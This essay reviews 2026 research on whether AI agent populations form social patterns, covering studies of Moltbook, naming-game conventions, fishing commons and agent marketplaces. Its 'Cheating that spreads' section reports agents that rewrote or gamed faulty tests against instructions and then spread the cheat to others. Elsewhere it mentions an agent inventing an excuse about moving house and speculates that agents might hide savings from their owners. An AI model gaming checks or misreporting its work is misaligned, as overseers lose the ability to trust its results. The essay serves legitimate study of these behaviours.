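A social pattern among AI agents, such as a court set up on a shared website, could have three explanations. The agents may be repeating their training text, which is full of courts. People may be steering them, for example by telling them to set one up. Or the situation may produce courts, because any agents with disputes to settle would create something similar, even if they had never read about one. The third explanation would be the most useful for forecasting, because the pattern should then appear wherever the situation does.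 If the agents are repeating text, the pattern should weaken as their circumstances become less like those people have written about. If people are steering them, the pattern is mostly evidence about those people.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026. Its agents mostly run on OpenClaw, free software that prompts an agent at regular intervals to work through a checklist. The owner can describe the agent's personality and beliefs in a file called SOUL.md, and Moltbook supplies further files with instructions for using the site.

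*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei et al., 2026) followed 27,269 agents for nine days, during which the agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It reports that they developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. One religion, Crustafarianism, had a lobster god, five tenets and 51 subscribers. But the study detected most of these institutions by counting keywords. Although the 99,952 mentions of governance show that agents wrote about governing, they are much weaker evidence that any agent governed another.

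The speed is also less impressive than it sounds. An agent that woke every four hours would have had only 18 to 30 turns in three to five days, but the agents started with descriptions of all these institutions, which took people thousands of years to invent.

Zhang and colleagues called the agents' sociality an illusion. Nearly 89 per cent of comments replied directly to a post, and no thread went more than four replies deep. Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs in which one agent replied to the other had replies in both directions. Almost half of the site's communities became inactive within an hour. Some 13.7 per cent of agents showed signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts or matching names. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, even though agents can post at any hour.

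*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to measure how much people were steering the agents. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post immediately makes the intervals uneven. Li took the gaps between each agent's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of 0.18. Gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 18 minutes and 15.5 hours have the same average but give a score of 1.66.

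Li scored 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. About 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 55 per cent scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, including the lobster religion and the claims of consciousness, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Security researchers had found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

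A security breach that took the site offline for about 44 hours provided a partial check on the method, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular agents had attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated their posts, because an agent that wakes on time but often finds nothing to post about would also look irregular. Regular timing shows only that nobody was prompting the agent at the time. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that a person still wrote the files that specify the agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules.

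Changes to Moltbook's own instructions are better evidence of steering, because agents fetched the new versions automatically. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts by about 120,000 agents over 40 days, and uses archived copies of the instructions to date six changes. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent. In February, the site had limited what new agents could do, and their average number of first-day actions fell from about 33 to 4.

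Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey firm limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice. Their evidence is stronger for limits than for steps. When the advice to upvote good comments became a step in the agents' checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. The study also had no comparison group that kept the old instructions. Agents kept some habits through all six changes to their instructions, including a flattering tone and a similar vocabulary in every community. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the underlying models, which fits the explanation that agents repeat what they learned in training.

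The shallow conversation on Moltbook is weak evidence that bots can't be sociable. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents had no lasting memory between sessions, and people who forgot every conversation would seem unsociable too. They also report that until March the checklist never told agents to look for replies to their own posts. Both limits make it unsurprising that 91 per cent of authors never returned to a thread they had started.

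Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, also blame missing memory. They found that agents hardly adapted to the agents they interacted with and that none stayed influential for long, and concluded that large numbers and frequent contact aren't enough to make agents socialise. Other evidence on whether agents learn from each other is mixed. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites a finding that agents respond much more to edits of SOUL.md than to social feedback. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites studies in which agents drifted away from their assigned roles and towards the kinds of post that earned upvotes. Observation alone can't easily settle the question, because owners can edit an agent's files at any time.

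### Conventions among copies of one model

Laboratory experiments study agents without owners. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of agents play a naming game. Most groups had 24 agents and the largest had 200, and every agent in a group ran on the same language model. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games but was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The groups still settled on a single letter, in about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

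The main confound is that the models' training data may have included descriptions of the game, since researchers had already published results from versions played by people. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the models recognised the game and reproduced its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is an important problem for such research but deny that it explains their findings.

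Convergence itself requires neither human writing nor language. In a simple mathematical model, agents remember the names they have encountered and use them to guess the next partner's choice, and their success rate rises in much the same way. Since people, language models and these simple agents all reach agreement, their shared situation is probably the main cause of it.

The choice of letter is harder to predict. In one test, agents running on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M. At first they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which isn't measurably different from chance. By their third game this rose to 56 per cent, because the model responded differently to mirror-image records. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while an agent with the opposite record chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Repeated play turned this small asymmetry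 into a strong group preference for M. Researchers could not have discovered this preference by asking one agent for its favourite letter, and it is hard to see how the model could have copied it from a published experiment.

Ashery and colleagues then planted agents that always played the other letter. The share of planted agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. So a forecaster could predict from the situation that bots will form conventions, but would have to test the particular model to learn which conventions it favours and how easily they change.

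These experiments also bear on whether copies coordinate automatically, as the members of a superorganism would need to. With ten letters to choose from, copies of the same model usually failed to match at first, but when they could choose from the whole alphabet, nearly all picked A. Copies can therefore coordinate without communicating if one choice stands out to all of them, but otherwise they have to learn from experience, much as Hanson argued against Shulman.

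The best evidence that a situation can produce a human-like pattern comes from pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error, which are much simpler than language models. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of these algorithms. In simulations, they learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and in small markets they often collude more than people do. They are not trained on text, so they cannot have learned this from accounts of cartels. Language-model agents have also divided up simulated markets between them, but they could have learned to do so from such accounts.

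### Scarcity and trade

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave five agents, all running on the same model, a shared lake containing 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's catch the remaining fish doubled, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. The lake would refill every month if each agent took 10 tonnes, but if each took 15, the remaining 25 tonnes would double to only 50, too little for the same catch the next month. Between catches, the agents could discuss what to do. Other runs replaced the lake with one of two similar resources. Most models soon exhausted the resource they shared, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

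More capable models don't always cooperate more. In 2025 David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied agents that could contribute to a common fund and choose whether to join a group that punished those who gave too little. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated less than some conventional models. Shared resources and common funds are standard examples in economics textbooks, so the agents in both studies may have recognised the exercise and given the textbook answer, whether selfish or cooperative.

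*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a harsher and more open-ended simulation. Its agents live on a grid, need energy to survive, have limited lifespans and can reproduce. They can also leave texts for later agents to read and revise. The study reports cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at governance and families of texts that developed from earlier ones. Because texts outlive their writers, researchers can see whether a practice outlasts the agents that began it, which they can't do with a short naming game.

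The study's weak point is how it identified these patterns. The simulation produced too much material for people to read, so another language model, the "AI Anthropologist", read the logs and described what the agents were doing. A model trained on human writing might describe a government where a human reader would describe a few agents leaving each other notes. The designers had also given the agents personality traits based on human psychology, so some of the variety in their behaviour came from people.

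In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic each received a $100 budget and told the company's model Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded real goods on their behalf for a week in four parallel markets, without human intervention. Only one market counted, and in it the 69 agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In two of the other markets, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference and rated the deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these markets and the weaker in the other, 17 preferred what the stronger model had got them, which could easily be due to chance.

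Employees could also tell their agents how to bargain. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand, and hardly any from the style of bargaining. There were also signs of repeated text. One agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, explained a delay by writing that it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online.

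Bots of unequal ability will probably get unequal deals in other markets too, as any agents that bargain would. But Project Deal is weak evidence about how large the gap would be, because the bots' owners were colleagues who had volunteered, were spending someone else's money and had little reason to exploit each other.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how a bad practice passes from one agent to another. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or stop and report the fault. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but the rate was 94 per cent when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated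 and an automatic check had accepted the result.

The researcher's wording accounted for some of the cheating. In one experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after being told in one sentence that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Four of 68 agents in teams cheated when they saw an empty record and were not given that sentence.

Vaid considers whether an accepted cheat spreads because agents take it as permission or because they learn a method that works. To compare these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. Of the agents who saw that the system had accepted the code, 96 per cent cheated. When a note added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate, 68 per cent still did. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, yet 34 per cent of the agents who saw the rejected code went on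 to cheat. Approval therefore makes a large difference, but a working example seems to matter too.

Like these agents, people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval, but the agents' behaviour depends heavily on the model. About 80 per cent of them ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In all 84 cases where an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Both models faced the same situation, so the situation alone can't explain the cheating.

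The habit of cheating didn't last long enough to count as social structure. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap narrowed, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Over three rounds, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

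In those networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Part of the gap may come from problems on which cheating was easier, because only the planted cheater's neighbours were chosen at random. Early warnings from honest agents could slow the spread. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

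Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Incidents outside the laboratory avoid these limits but are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents that could read a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have needed little encouragement. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents saw a cheat.

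### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could help to show which explanation is right by running the fishing game under two rules. Under the first, the remaining fish double each month, so each of the five agents should take 10 tonnes. Under the second, somebody restocks the lake to 100 tonnes every month, however few fish are left. Each agent can then take 20 tonnes, and one that takes only 10 halves its catch for no benefit.

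The researchers would also describe the game in two ways, once as fishing and once with invented words for the lake, the fish and the catch. They would randomly give each agent an owner's instruction to be sparing, an instruction to take as much as possible, or no instruction. Finally, they would include simple learning algorithms that have never read any text. The explanations predict different results:

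| Source of restraint | Lake restocked every month | Invented words | Owner's instructions | Algorithms that read nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Agents still hold back | Restraint weakens | Little effect | No restraint |
| Steering by people | Depends on the instructions | Little change | Large effect | No restraint unless programmed |
| The situation | Agents take 20 tonnes | Little change | Little effect | Restraint where it pays |

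The explanations can also combine, since agents might hold back partly because the game rewards restraint and partly because overfishing is a familiar story. Researchers could use random assignment to estimate how much each contributes. They would first have to check that the agents understood the version with invented words, as Ashery and colleagues did with their game, because a confused agent might look like one that could no longer rely on a memorised answer. The simple algorithms would also need many practice games, so only their final behaviour could be compared with the agents' behaviour.

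Existing studies have tried parts of this design. Zerhoudi and colleagues observed changes in instructions but couldn't assign them at random. Vaid varied a few words but used only language models. Running the full version on Moltbook would require the owners' cooperation.

### Three research programmes

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose studying agent societies in their own right, instead of as collections of individual agents or simulations of people. They set four conditions for a society. Its members must pursue their own objectives or those of their users, live under shared rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large enough numbers and for long enough to produce complex collective patterns. A team of agents that plans, writes and reviews one program fails the first condition because its members serve a single goal. Two agents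 haggling over a price fail the last condition because there are too few of them.

Lee and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, nobody has yet created a society of AI agents. Moltbook has enough agents, but outsiders can't tell how far they decide for themselves. The conditions are useful for comparing studies, but requiring shared rules could hinder forecasting. One of the main questions for forecasters is whether agents without rules would create some, and a population with none would not count as a society.

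*From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (Bülbül, 2026) starts from patterns instead of whole societies. Its central idea is the "artificial social fact", a pattern that arises from repeated interaction between agents, can't be reduced to any one of them, and then shapes the behaviour of others. The idea adapts the sociologist Émile Durkheim's account of social facts such as language, which no speaker invented but every speaker has to use. The convention that Ashery and colleagues' agents reached is a good candidate. A further test would be to replace the agents one at a time and see whether the newcomers still use the chosen letter once all the original agents are gone.

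Bülbül also warns against reading human feelings into what agents write. An agent may write that it trusts another, but researchers should measure whether it then checks the other agent's work less often. So far the programme consists of a definition and a list of questions. It requires less than Lee and colleagues do, so researchers can start with the populations they already have.

Others want to design institutions for agents rather than wait to see what emerges. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) uses the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society has to obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides these functions into 16 institutions and then into 64 smaller tasks. In the agents and services built around OpenClaw, Ruan found evidence for at most 19 per cent of the tasks and no working coordination between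 the institutions.

Ruan presents the scheme as a specification for designers and doesn't claim that agents will behave as it requires. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which strict enforcement reduced collusion between agents, which is some evidence that institutions can help. But in the list of 64 tasks, Ruan assumes that agents need what people need. For example, the list includes an institution for kinship and socialisation, and Ruan faults existing frameworks for AI governance for leaving it out. Training takes the place of childhood for bots, so those frameworks may not need one.

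Ruan also has a stake in the answer. A companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes to supply many of the missing institutions through a blockchain and a digital token from NetX, Ruan's employer.

### Agents that don't support themselves

Only Ruan's programme, of the three, requires a society to obtain its own resources, and none of the populations described here does so. Owners paid for the computers that ran Moltbook's agents, and an agent whose posts nobody read could continue for as long as its owner kept paying. Three quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous before the shutdown disappeared from the later data, probably because their owners didn't log them in again, regardless of what the agents had been doing. The agents' survival is therefore evidence of their owners' attention, and only weak evidence of which agents would prosper if they had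 to pay for their own hardware.

The forecasts of wages and population depend on that pressure, and on copying whenever it is profitable. In Project Deal, the agents earned nothing for themselves and couldn't make copies. TerraLingua's agents have to find energy and can reproduce, but the simulation supplies the energy, the researchers pay for the computers, and the agents can't build another machine to run on, however well they cooperate.

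These populations are also very young. Even an agent that woke every half hour throughout the 40 days of the longest Moltbook study would have had only 1,920 turns. Fashions can come and go in that time, but it is too short to show whether agents would honour a debt for years or keep a court running after its founders had gone. Owners can also end any quarrel by editing a file or switching an agent off, so the agents have never had to keep order without that help.

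A better test would let agents keep their earnings, charge them for computing, allow the successful ones to pay for copies, and shut down any that ran out of money. Researchers could then measure how far pay fell and whether copies of the same agent pooled their savings. But unless the law changed, the savings would still belong to the agents' owners, who could take them at any time. Agents might therefore save less or hide their savings, for reasons that wouldn't apply in a society where they owned their earnings.
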